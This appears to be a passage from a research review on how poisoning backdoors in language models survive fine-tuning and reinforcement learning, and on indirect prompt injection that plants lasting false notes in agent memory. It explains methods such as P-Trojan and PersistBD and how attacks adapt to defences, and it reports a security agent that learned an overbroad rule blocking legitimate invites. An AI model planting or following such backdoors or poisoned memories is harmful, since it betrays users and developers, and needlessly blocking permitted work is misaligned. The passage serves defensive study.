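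The attacker tried four attacks. Three used a trigger to try to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests (jailbreaking). The fourth had no trigger and affected every user. It made the model favour one product over another or accept a false claim, such as California being larger than Texas.

All the attacks except jailbreaking had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and the model behaved normally without it. The backdoor survived even when the attacker supplied only 0.001% of the tokens. For false facts and product preferences, however, Zhang and colleagues checked which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability, so the results don't show how often it would generate the false one on its own.

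The jailbreaking backdoor didn't make the models measurably less safe, but the trigger still changed their answers, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with so little pretraining may be unable to learn such a complicated behaviour. The training data may also have mattered, because the attacker took harmful requests from a public dataset and the safety training used the same dataset with safe answers. In Dai and Li's image tests, clean examples that looked like poisoned ones but taught the opposite also wore backdoors away. Such examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because ordinary chats also teach a model to answer sensible requests sensibly, and the gibberish backdoor survived those.

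### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs hardly changes as the dataset grows. If the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, poisoning larger datasets would be harder, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

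Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset. The backdoor, which made the models produce gibberish, failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The pattern also held when they used fine-tuning to plant a jailbreaking backdoor in Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

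These results show how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor, but little about how long the backdoor persists. The poisoned documents were scattered at random through pretraining, so the model never went long without seeing one. With 250 documents, on average only 0.4% of the training remains after the last one, so the model was tested soon after the poisoning ended.

### What happened when the poison stopped

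Souly and colleagues studied persistence separately, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Its developers published copies of the weights from many points in pretraining, so the researchers could resume pretraining from one, add poison and then continue on clean text. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

Attack success started near 100% and fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 clean training steps, so measuring only once could have misidentified which lasted longer.

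In another test, the researchers poisoned the model for five steps near the end of pretraining, then trained it on clean text for the last 995 steps. Each tenfold increase in the number of clean steps lowered the attack's success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If the rate fell from 90% to 75% between clean steps 10 and 100, for example, it would reach 60% at step 1,000. But the learning rate was at its lowest during this stage, and a higher one might have erased the backdoor much sooner.

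Clean training also helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Right after the poisoning, phrases that only resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor. A little clean training stopped most of these false activations, while the real trigger still worked.

Fine-tuning removed some backdoors almost completely. In Llama 3.1, the attack's success rate dropped to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Far fewer examples were needed when they directly opposed the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, the German backdoor and then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply reduced the success rate, which fell below 30% at 100 examples but never quite reached zero. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero.

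### Why this doesn't contradict *Sleeper Agents*

The two studies tested different models. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted longer in larger models and that supervised fine-tuning removed them best in smaller ones, so the result for Pythia is what one would expect from their findings. GPT-3.5-turbo is a large model, but Souly and colleagues point out that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably trains only a small add-on. If so, the backdoor occupied relatively few weights, and further fine-tuning could easily change them.

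The clean data was also unusually well matched to the attack, because the researchers knew that the backdoor made the model answer in German and wrote examples that taught it to answer in English. A developer who doesn't know about the attack can't write such examples for every possible behaviour. Safety training covers harmful requests because developers expect them, but rewarding a model for being helpful, honest and harmless may do little to discourage subtle security flaws in code.

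The studies also used different amounts of poison. GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000, while Hubinger and colleagues used a large amount of malicious data, so their backdoors may have been stronger to begin with. Neither study varied model size, behaviour and training data one at a time under the other's conditions, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

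### Stating a rule instead of demonstrating it

Zhang and colleagues' poisoned documents were imitation chats in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant behaved as the attacker wanted. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared these with ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers and change logs, that state the connection between trigger and behaviour as a fact.

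The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run a program from the attacker's server when it encountered a trigger.

They also compared two kinds of trigger. A rare string hardly ever appears by chance, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. An ordinary string turns up naturally in the intended victim's own requests. The table shows attack success for the largest model after all post-training.

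| Trigger | Poison that states the rule | Poison that demonstrates the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 tries. This measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it gives much higher success rates than a single try would. A rate of 92.7% over 32 tries could mean an average as low as 8% per try.

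Clean training strengthened this backdoor at first. It rarely worked straight after pretraining because the model hadn't learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, and the backdoor's success rate with the ordinary string reached 92.0%. The rate was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning could easily have missed the backdoor.

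Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of responding, which clean chats then replace. A stated rule may become a belief, and post-training can teach the model new habits without correcting it. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison wasn't perfectly even, since the documents that stated the rule came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20. Behaviour taught by demonstrations can also last if it is simple, as the gibberish backdoor did at the same share of poison.

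The results at lower doses are less certain. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in the one model the researchers trained this way. Even at the full dose, this model's training run gave a success rate of 20.0%, far above the three-run average of 10.5%, so chance plays a large part. The near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found may not apply to a more complicated action that also has to survive post-training.

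### Choosing a trigger that clean training preserves

An attacker can publish a poisoned model for others to download instead of planting poison on the web. The attacker then controls all the training before release but none of it afterwards. Cui and colleagues designed P-Trojan, the gradient-aligned backdoor from the first section, for this situation. The attacker searches for a trigger text that aligns the attack's gradient with that of a chosen clean task, then plants the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning.

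The chosen task was labelling the sentiment of sentences, and the trigger made the model refuse to answer. In the first round of later training, a user fine-tuned the model on clean sentiment examples to remove the backdoor. The success rates given earlier, 70% for an ordinary backdoor and 100% for P-Trojan, came from this round on the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters. On two slightly larger models, the ordinary backdoor's success rate ended at 0% and 4%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%. The ordinary backdoor had never worked well on the model where it ended at 0%.

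Cui and colleagues describe this clean-up as the worst case for the attacker, because the user trains on the task the attacker targeted. But P-Trojan's trigger is chosen to make the backdoor survive training on that task, so training on something else is arguably a harder test. In the second round, the user taught the model mathematics and programming, and the result depended on how the user protected its old skills. The table gives the figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

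| How the user trained on mathematics and code | Attack success | Sentiment accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed all weights | 67% | 81% | 46% | 46% |
| Changed all weights, with replay of sentiment examples | 100% | 88% | 41% | 46% |
| Froze part of the model | 100% | 95% | 58% | 10% |

The replayed examples were clean, but they kept the model training on the task to which P-Trojan had tied its backdoor. All the main tests used replay in this round, so the reported persistence of 99% to 100% depends partly on the user choosing replay. Without it, the attack still worked two thirds of the time.

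The models were very small by the standards of 2026, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the attacker had complete control of them before release. The backdoor was also fairly easy to detect in use. A detector that examines a model's internal activity caught 99% of inputs with the trigger, but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If one input in a thousand contained the trigger, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector would correctly flag 99 and raise about 9,990 false alarms. That is too many for a person to check, but it might be acceptable if the system just sent flagged inputs to a different model.

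### Coding agents lose most of a backdoor in fine-tuning

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in a more realistic setting, in which a developer downloads a poisoned model and trains it to fix software. The developer first uses supervised fine-tuning on records of successful repairs, then reinforcement learning. A piece of text in the code triggers the agent to send a file of passwords to the attacker.

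The ordinary backdoor worked 100% of the time before the developer's training. After supervised fine-tuning, it worked 8% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion, and 7% in one with 30 billion. The researchers gave the agent only one try per test, so these rates aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues.

Zhan and colleagues then asked why some backdoors survive fine-tuning and others fade. Under the first-order rule, the attack's loss after a clean step depends on its loss before the step, which they call strength, and on how well the attack's gradient lines up with the clean one, which they call compatibility. They built variants of a poisoned model that differed mainly in one of these factors and fine-tuned each in the same way. With compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate and the strongest up to 95%. Higher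 compatibility also generally helped backdoors survive, but less consistently.

Their attack, PersistBD, improves both factors before the attacker releases the model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the refined backdoor still had a 74% success rate after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The rates were 37% and 36% in the largest model, and 21% and 22% in the smallest. Without the developer's data, the attacker estimated the effect of clean training from other repair tasks.

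Compatibility also helped keep the backdoor hidden. When the researchers left compatibility out of the refinement, the model misbehaved on 99% of clean inputs, and the backdoor disappeared early in the developer's fine-tuning. It may have disappeared partly because clean examples directly correct misbehavior on clean inputs. They can't directly correct a well-hidden backdoor because they don't contain its trigger.

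A careful developer would probably have rejected the largest poisoned model. Planting the ordinary backdoor cut the share of problems it could fix in a standard test from 34% to 7%, and its score didn't recover during the developer's training. The 7-billion-parameter model did poorly on the test even before it was poisoned, so its score couldn't fall much.

The choice of data also greatly affected the results. In earlier tests, the sets used for planting, testing and later training overlapped slightly, and the ordinary backdoor kept 40% success in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest. When the researchers kept the tasks strictly separate, those figures fell to 20% and 8%. The tests of strength and compatibility used the earlier data, so they are better evidence that both factors matter than of how much they matter.

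Another 3,100 updates on the same data only reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 20% to 17%, and it then settled at 16%. When the researchers switched to repair records that the model hadn't seen, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. Small gradients on data the model had already seen would explain the difference. But the new records came from failed repairs and that run was longer, so the difference may not be due to the new data alone. Still, a system that constantly learns from new data may lose a backdoor that survives one long round of fine-tuning.

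### Why a positive similarity still lost ground

The results of Zhan and colleagues help explain why the ordinary backdoor of Cui and colleagues, discussed in the first section, weakened during clean training even though its gradient similarity with the clean task was positive, at 0.20.

The place of measurement could matter most. Gradients at the output of the last layer, which Cui and colleagues compared, can disagree with gradients for the weights even in a single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights. Let $u_a$ and $u_c$ be the gradients at the layer's output for one attack input and one clean input, and $x_a$ and $x_c$ the inputs to the layer. The gradient for the weights is the product of the output gradient and the input, so the similarity between the two weight gradients is

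$$\cos(g_a,g_c)=\cos(u_a,u_c)\,\cos(x_a,x_c)$$

If the similarity is 0.20 between the outputs and −0.5 between the inputs, it is −0.10 between the weight gradients. A small training step on clean data would then weaken the backdoor. A real model has many layers and averages over many examples, so its overall similarity can differ even more from the value at the last layer.

Zhan and colleagues measured gradients for the weights themselves. Compatibility was negative for the ordinary backdoor in all three of their models and became slightly positive after the refinement. This shows that an ordinary backdoor can conflict with clean training in the weight gradients. It doesn't prove that the weight gradients in the earlier study conflicted, because Zhan and colleagues used a measure with a different scale and a backdoor that produced a different behavior.

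P-Trojan may also have survived partly because it started out stronger. Two backdoors can both work every time at release even if the attacker's answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives in one model and far more probable in the other. For the 7-billion-parameter coding model, the refinement made the attack's loss about 30 times lower than that of the ordinary backdoor, which had already worked in every test. Cui and colleagues report the success rate at release but not how much more probable the attacker's answer was than the alternatives.

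Zhan and colleagues also tried the P-Trojan method on their coding agent, using the earlier, overlapping data. P-Trojan raised the attack's success rate after fine-tuning from 40% to 52%, PersistBD raised it to 80%, and the two together raised it to 100%. On its own, choosing a better trigger therefore helped much less here than in the sentiment tests.

### Why reinforcement learning changes so little

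Reinforcement learning left backdoors nearly unchanged in three studies of agents. In one of them, *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned a customer-service agent to leak users' personal details. The success measures differ between studies, so the table is useful only for comparing its two columns.

| Study and backdoor | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
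|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, stated rule, ordinary string | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, stated rule, rare string | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues, ordinary, 7 billion | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, ordinary, 30 billion | 7% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, refined, 7 billion | 74% | 76% |

Boisvert and colleagues attribute their result to the reward. The agent earned it by completing the customer's task, which it could do even while leaking data. But the trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent had no occasion to leak data, and a penalty for leaks would never have applied.

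In the coding study, reinforcement learning was also unlikely to overwrite the backdoor by accident. It used a twentieth as many updates as the supervised fine-tuning, at no more than a hundredth of the learning rate. If each update moves the weights in proportion to the learning rate, reinforcement learning moved them at most 1/2,000 as far as fine-tuning did. Longer training or a higher learning rate could have a different effect, but the study didn't test either.

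In some cases the success rate went up. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in a task, the success rate of the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, and that of the refined one in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34% to 42%. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so these increases of six and eight successes could be chance.

### When clean fine-tuning hardly helps

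Boisvert and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning, and their results look much worse for the defender than those from the coding agents. They planted backdoors in models for customer service and for using websites, then fine-tuned the models on thousands of clean examples. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service and 100% of the time in web use. The clean examples for the web agent came from the dataset the attacker had poisoned, with the malicious examples removed.

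Heavy poisoning doesn't obviously explain the gap. Half of the customer-service examples and a quarter of the web examples were poisoned, but so were half of the examples used to create the coding backdoor. The tests differed, since Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, while Zhan and colleagues checked only the agent's next response. The coding developer may also have trained harder, making 3,000 updates that went through 5,000 long records several times. The customer-service developer had at most 5,000 examples, and only 70 of them came from the kind of task in the test. Nobody has run both backdoors through the same fine-tuning.

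A defence that looks for suspicious patterns in a model's weights flagged every attack on these agents, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks. The defence has to learn what normal activity looks like from examples, and the examples available to the researchers were too different from the agents' actual work.

The same study describes a way for poison to enter an agent's training without anyone tampering with the dataset. Developers often let a strong model explore websites or tools, record what it does and train a cheaper agent on the records. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can plant instructions there that trick the strong model into leaking data. The cheaper agent then learns to do the same from the records. The planted instructions fooled the cheaper agent in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks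 before this training, and in 100% and 92% after it. The study didn't test how long this effect would last under further training on clean data.

### Whether larger models keep backdoors longer

Hu and colleagues, like Hubinger and colleagues, found that poisoning persisted more in larger models. When they used the stated rule and the ordinary string, the attack's success rate after all the post-training was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three models were trained on the same amount of poison, so the larger ones either learned more from it or kept more of what they learned.

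The coding agents don't follow this pattern. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor still worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the refined backdoor also lasted best in the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model came from a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word, so its size may be misleading. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the particular model and didn't rise steadily with size.

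The leading models of 2026 are far larger than those in most of these experiments and go through much more post-training. Their size may help a backdoor last, but the extra post-training gives clean data more opportunity to overwrite it. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers measure the net effect in their own models by planting harmless backdoors during pretraining and checking which ones still work when training ends.

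## Attacks stored in the memory of AI agents, 2025 and 2026

AI agents often read text that their users didn't write, such as web pages, emails and shared files. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such text for the agent to follow. Early benchmarks tested these attacks within a single session, since the hidden instructions normally left the agent's context when the session ended. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people often assumed that defences against prompt injection would also protect an agent's memory.

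Memory can make such an attack outlast the session. Some agents, like the assistant in the first section, learn by keeping notes instead of changing their weights. An agent of this kind receives the relevant notes with each new request, and it may treat a note from an attacker as something its user told it.

### Write, keep, retrieve, act

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this process with a simple notation. Let $M_t$ be the contents of the memory after session $t$, $x_t$ the user's request in that session, and $\tau_t$ the record of everything the agent read and did. Before the session, the software retrieves some notes, $c_t$. Afterwards, it updates the memory:

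$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t),\qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

Here $\rho$ is the search method, and $U$ covers everything the system does when it saves, such as summarising a session or merging notes. Suppose the agent reads the poison in session $t_0$. To affect a later session $t$, the poison has to get into $M_{t_0}$ and still be in $M_{t-1}$. The search then has to include it in $c_t$, and the model has to act on it.

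As an illustration with invented numbers, let the chance of writing the poison be $w=0.8$, the chance that it survives each later update $s=0.95$, the chance of retrieving it in any one session $r=0.4$, and the chance that the model then acts on it $a=0.25$. If these chances are independent, the attack works in the $k$-th later session with probability

$$w\,s^{k-1}\,r\,a$$

which is 8% in the first later session and 5% in the tenth. But the attacker may need only one success, and the chance of at least one in ten sessions is about 44%. Halving the chance of writing the poison would reduce this to 22%. Deleting every note after five sessions would reduce it to 30%.

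### One poisoned document in five memory systems

Yang and colleagues tested real memory systems on 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each 3 to 60 tasks long. They poisoned something the agent read in the first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The attacker's goals included transferring money and making the agent recommend a particular hotel. The table shows results for sequences with one kind of work, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

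| Memory system | What it stores | Poison written | Poison retrieved in later tasks | Agent acted on retrieved poison | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full session records | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% |
| Letta | Core notes plus searchable records | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
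| Graphiti | Session records and a graph of relations | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |

The systems differed most in how often they retrieved the poison. Graphiti nearly always stored it, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, the stored record contained the poison word for word, but the retrieved facts left it out. In Memora, a search that finds a harmless fact can also return the full record of the session that fact came from, including any poison. Mem0 lost much of the poison when saving sessions to memory, perhaps because a model picks out facts from each session and drops the rest.

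The attack's successes with A-MEM were also clustered in certain runs. It worked at least once in 46% of runs, but would have done so in about 75% if each later task had an independent 21% chance of going wrong.

Yang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the poison for each memory system over several rounds. The share of later tasks affected rose to 46% for Letta and 44% for A-MEM, but only to 9% for Graphiti. Letta retrieved the rewritten poison only slightly more often, but when it did, the agent acted on it 64% of the time, up from 24%.

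A successful attack can also leave new copies of itself. When the agent acts on a poisoned note, the memory system may save the session's record of what it did as another note. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison before the rewriting retrieved at least one later copy, compared with 37% to 63% afterwards. The experiment may understate the problem, because Yang and colleagues left retrieved notes out of the saved records to prevent automatic copying.

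### How other notes crowd out the poison

In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the attack mostly weakened over time. With four of the memory systems, it affected a smaller share of tasks after 30 later sessions than in the first ten. With Letta, the share stayed at about 15%, probably because Letta loads its core notes, including any poison in them, into every session, whether or not they match the user's request.

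Yang and colleagues also tested memories that already held about 50 ordinary conversations when the agent read the poison. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% with an empty memory to 8%, and the attack never worked in a later task. The earlier notes may have influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory. In Memora, the attack still affected 5% of later tasks and succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. Testing with an empty memory can therefore exaggerate the risk to established users and rank the memory systems in the wrong order.

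Unlike overwriting in a network's weights, crowding out may leave the poisoned note unchanged in the store, where a request that matches it closely can bring it back.

### Requests that revive a dormant note

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call "sleeper memory poisoning" in *Hidden in Memory*. In this attack, a document causes an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The memory has no effect until a later conversation touches on the same subject. They tested six models on 700 combinations of documents and false memories.

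In the tests where the model decided what to save, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories meant to influence conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64%. Claude saved 6.5% of the false memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, while the other models saved 67% to 97%.

The researchers then started new conversations with a false memory already in the store. The ranges below cover all six models.

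| | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: false memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversation: model acted on it once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent task: false memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent task: model acted on it once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |

A persistence test that used only unrelated requests could miss such an attack. The table also shows why a long gap between poisoning and use doesn't necessarily protect the user. If the user doesn't mention the subject for months, the note may stay in memory, unused, until they do, although the study tested only one later session and didn't measure how long a false memory lasts.

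Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and got the false memory saved in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results confirm that the attacks work on real products but don't show how often a typical attempt would succeed.

### Saving freely and loading automatically

The software around a model, often called a harness, affects how long poison lasts. Dash and colleagues compared two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model and 3,240 test cases. On average, Hermes wrote the poison to memory in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Stored poison affected a later session 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for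 OpenClaw.

Dash and colleagues give two main reasons. First, Hermes has looser rules about what to save and condenses its memory more readily, which gives poison more chances to get in. Second, it loads its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the agent runs a search. Both features help an agent with long projects, so removing them would make it worse at that work.

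Hermes can also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, called a skill, and refine it with each run. Attackers got a harmful step into a skill in 58% of attempts. Dash and colleagues argue that later refinements could entrench that step, because the agent treats a run without errors as evidence that the procedure works. They didn't measure this over repeated runs.

The gap between OpenClaw and Hermes depends on the test. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on both programs, using their built-in memory and three models. The full attack succeeded in 41% to 59% of cases on OpenClaw and 35% to 65% on Hermes, and neither was consistently safer. In at least one of these cases, the later task told the agent to search its memory. Such an instruction removes any protection OpenClaw gets from searching only when necessary.

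Summaries can make a bad note last longer by dropping the details that would expose it. Dash and colleagues point out that the instructions for summarizing an agent's memory typically don't require the agent to separate the user's words from outside text. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that reads a supplier's document with payment details valid only until 30 June. If the summary keeps the payment details but omits the date, the memory no longer shows that they expire, and the agent may send a payment to an obsolete account in July.

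### Checks before a note is saved

One defence is to inspect each note before saving it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on ten models and three kinds of memory, using 1,227 cases. Some attacks used a single openly false note. Others used several notes that looked harmless separately but misled the model when it retrieved them together. A third kind used a dormant note that affected the model only in a particular situation. The table shows how often the poison changed the model's answer as the attacker intended.

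| Defence | Single false note | Several notes combined | Dormant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Prefer reliable sources when retrieving | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Check each new note for consistency | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Have a language model judge each new note | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Combine several defences | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checking notes one at a time has a structural blind spot, because the harm may not exist until the model combines the notes or a particular situation arises. Their argument is sound, but the blind spot is only partial, since the consistency check still prevented more than half of the attacks of both subtler kinds that would otherwise have succeeded. Accuracy without poison stayed at about 94%.

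Detectors designed for prompt injection did less well in tests by Dash and colleagues. The best of the four caught 68% of memory attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of attacks that contained obvious instructions or repetition, but under half of those that resembled ordinary facts or experiences. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks brought little overall improvement.

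Attackers can also adapt to defenses. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve the instructions that tell a model not to save memories from outside documents. With the improved instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved 6% of the false memories about conversations. When the attacker had access to these instructions and redesigned the attack, the model saved 65%.

### Why instructions help less after the note is stored

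Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested OpenClaw and the coding agent Claude Code with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. The agents read text, images and PDF files containing a hidden rule that would make them share private information during later office tasks. On average, the rule entered OpenClaw's memory in 74% of attempts and Claude Code's in 67%. Once stored, it caused a leak in a new session 56% of the time in OpenClaw and 82% of the time in Claude Code.

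The researchers also tested how well the rule held up after the agents did other work. They gave each agent up to five harmless documents to read before the task that would set off the leak, and tried four kinds of task. In all eight combinations of agent and task, the success rate was lower after five documents than at the start, and the average fell from 80% to 67%. The researchers report no consistent decline, and the rates did rise and fall in between. On Claude Code, the success rate fell only from 97% to 93% for calendar events, but from 87% to 50% for filling in forms.

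Huang and colleagues tested a defence against the calendar attack in which they placed a safety reminder before and after the user's request. When the agent read an outside document, the reminder was not to save rules from it without the user's confirmation. In later tasks, the reminder was to get confirmation before following a stored rule to disclose information.

| | Claude Code, without reminder | Claude Code, with reminder | OpenClaw, without reminder | OpenClaw, with reminder |
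|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule saved from an image | 66% | 2% | 50% | 0% |
| Rule saved from a PDF | 83% | 7% | 53% | 0% |
| Rule saved from plain text | 97% | 84% | 100% | 67% |
| Stored rule caused a leak later | 97% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

The reminder greatly reduced memory writes from images and PDFs, but it made almost no difference once the rule was in memory. The agent may have mistaken the stored rule for the user's own wish and so seen nothing to confirm, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The reminder might work better against a weaker attack, since the calendar attack was the strongest of their four. An operator who adds such an instruction after an attack can't assume that it will protect against notes already in memory.

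### Labels that record where a note came from

A label can mark which notes the model should distrust. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this on simulated office work lasting 60 sessions, with 150 planted notes for each of six models. In one version, the model could see whether each note came from the user or an outside document. In another, the software also blocked actions based on outside notes until the user approved them. The table shows the share of planted notes that later caused a wrong action.

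| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Visible labels were nearly enough for four models and worked much better than the general reminder. But the models and attacks were different, and Motwani's planted notes were simple and not designed to get around the labels. Enforcement is safer because an operator may not know whether a new model will respect the labels.

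User review fails when the user approves bad requests. The attack still succeeded 5% of the time against Llama because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, the attack succeeded 15% of the time. Real people who see many such requests may well stop reading them carefully.

Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement also reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user. That share fell from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. The user had to confirm or supply each legitimate fact from an outside document, such as a supplier's new bank account. They had to do this only once per fact, because the system then treated that fact as trusted.

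Showing labels without enforcing them sometimes led to more questions for the user than enforcing them did. When the software merged a user's statement with an outside note on the same subject, it labeled the result untrusted, so cautious models asked the user again. Of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 130 exchanges, 55 concerned something the user had already supplied. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted notes with untrusted ones.

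### Expiry and limits on size

Motwani's system also deleted outside notes after 20 sessions. This limits how long a poisoned note can stay dormant, but it deletes useful notes too. With enforcement on, three models that had previously found every detail they needed missed 1% to 4% of them. Poison can also remain past its expiry date if the system treats a summary of an old note as new. Motwani's system gave a merged note the earliest expiry date of its parts.

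Limiting the size of an agent's memory may not push out poison the way a moving data window does in a filter, because the memory usually keeps the notes that look useful instead of the newest ones. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a small memory that scored notes only by usefulness gave no protection, and attacks succeeded about 80% of the time. When the score also penalised notes of doubtful origin, the attack success rate fell to zero, and poison already in the memory fell to a fifth of its earlier level within three rounds. If the attacker could forge the origin, the success rate rose to 30% with fifteen poisoned notes.

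Ranking untrusted notes too low can make an agent's memory useless. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system whose accuracy on a question set fell from 85% to 30% when false notes made up 1.2% of its memory. The system's content filter blocked none of the 360 false notes. Ranking untrusted notes lower didn't solve the problem, because the evidence needed for an answer can also come from untrusted sources. At one setting of this penalty, the system retrieved no useful evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

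### A defence that learned to block legitimate work

Some defences keep their own memory. Self-Evolving Defense (SED), for example, examines an agent's actions, writes a security rule when it finds harm, and applies that rule in later sessions. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, November 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this process without breaking into the memory or fooling the judge.

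An agent read content on a workplace messaging system that contained a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent added the outsider, and SED correctly classified the action as harmful. But SED wrote an overly broad rule that treated adding people to channels as unsafe in itself, when the problem was that the request came from untrusted content.

With the rule in memory, the agent completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to invite or add people. Without the poisoned episode, SED completed all 50. Unrelated tasks were unaffected. SED still blocked all 60 attempts at the original attack, so an operator who measured only security would not have noticed the problem.

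One poisoned episode was enough to create the rule, and further ones didn't broaden it. As the agent did more harmless work, its success on legitimate requests recovered to about 60% to 65%, but the rule stayed in memory. This partial recovery resembles how other poisoned notes were crowded out, although Noor and Jiang don't establish its cause.

Two methods were tried for keeping new rules narrow. Showing SED a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack raised success to 82%, from 52% in a fresh set of poisoned runs. Testing each proposed rule on automatically generated legitimate requests, and rewriting it if it blocked them, raised success to 88%. On a second model, the first method did better, with 72% success compared with 60% for the second. In some remaining failures, the rule was already narrow enough but the agent applied it too cautiously.

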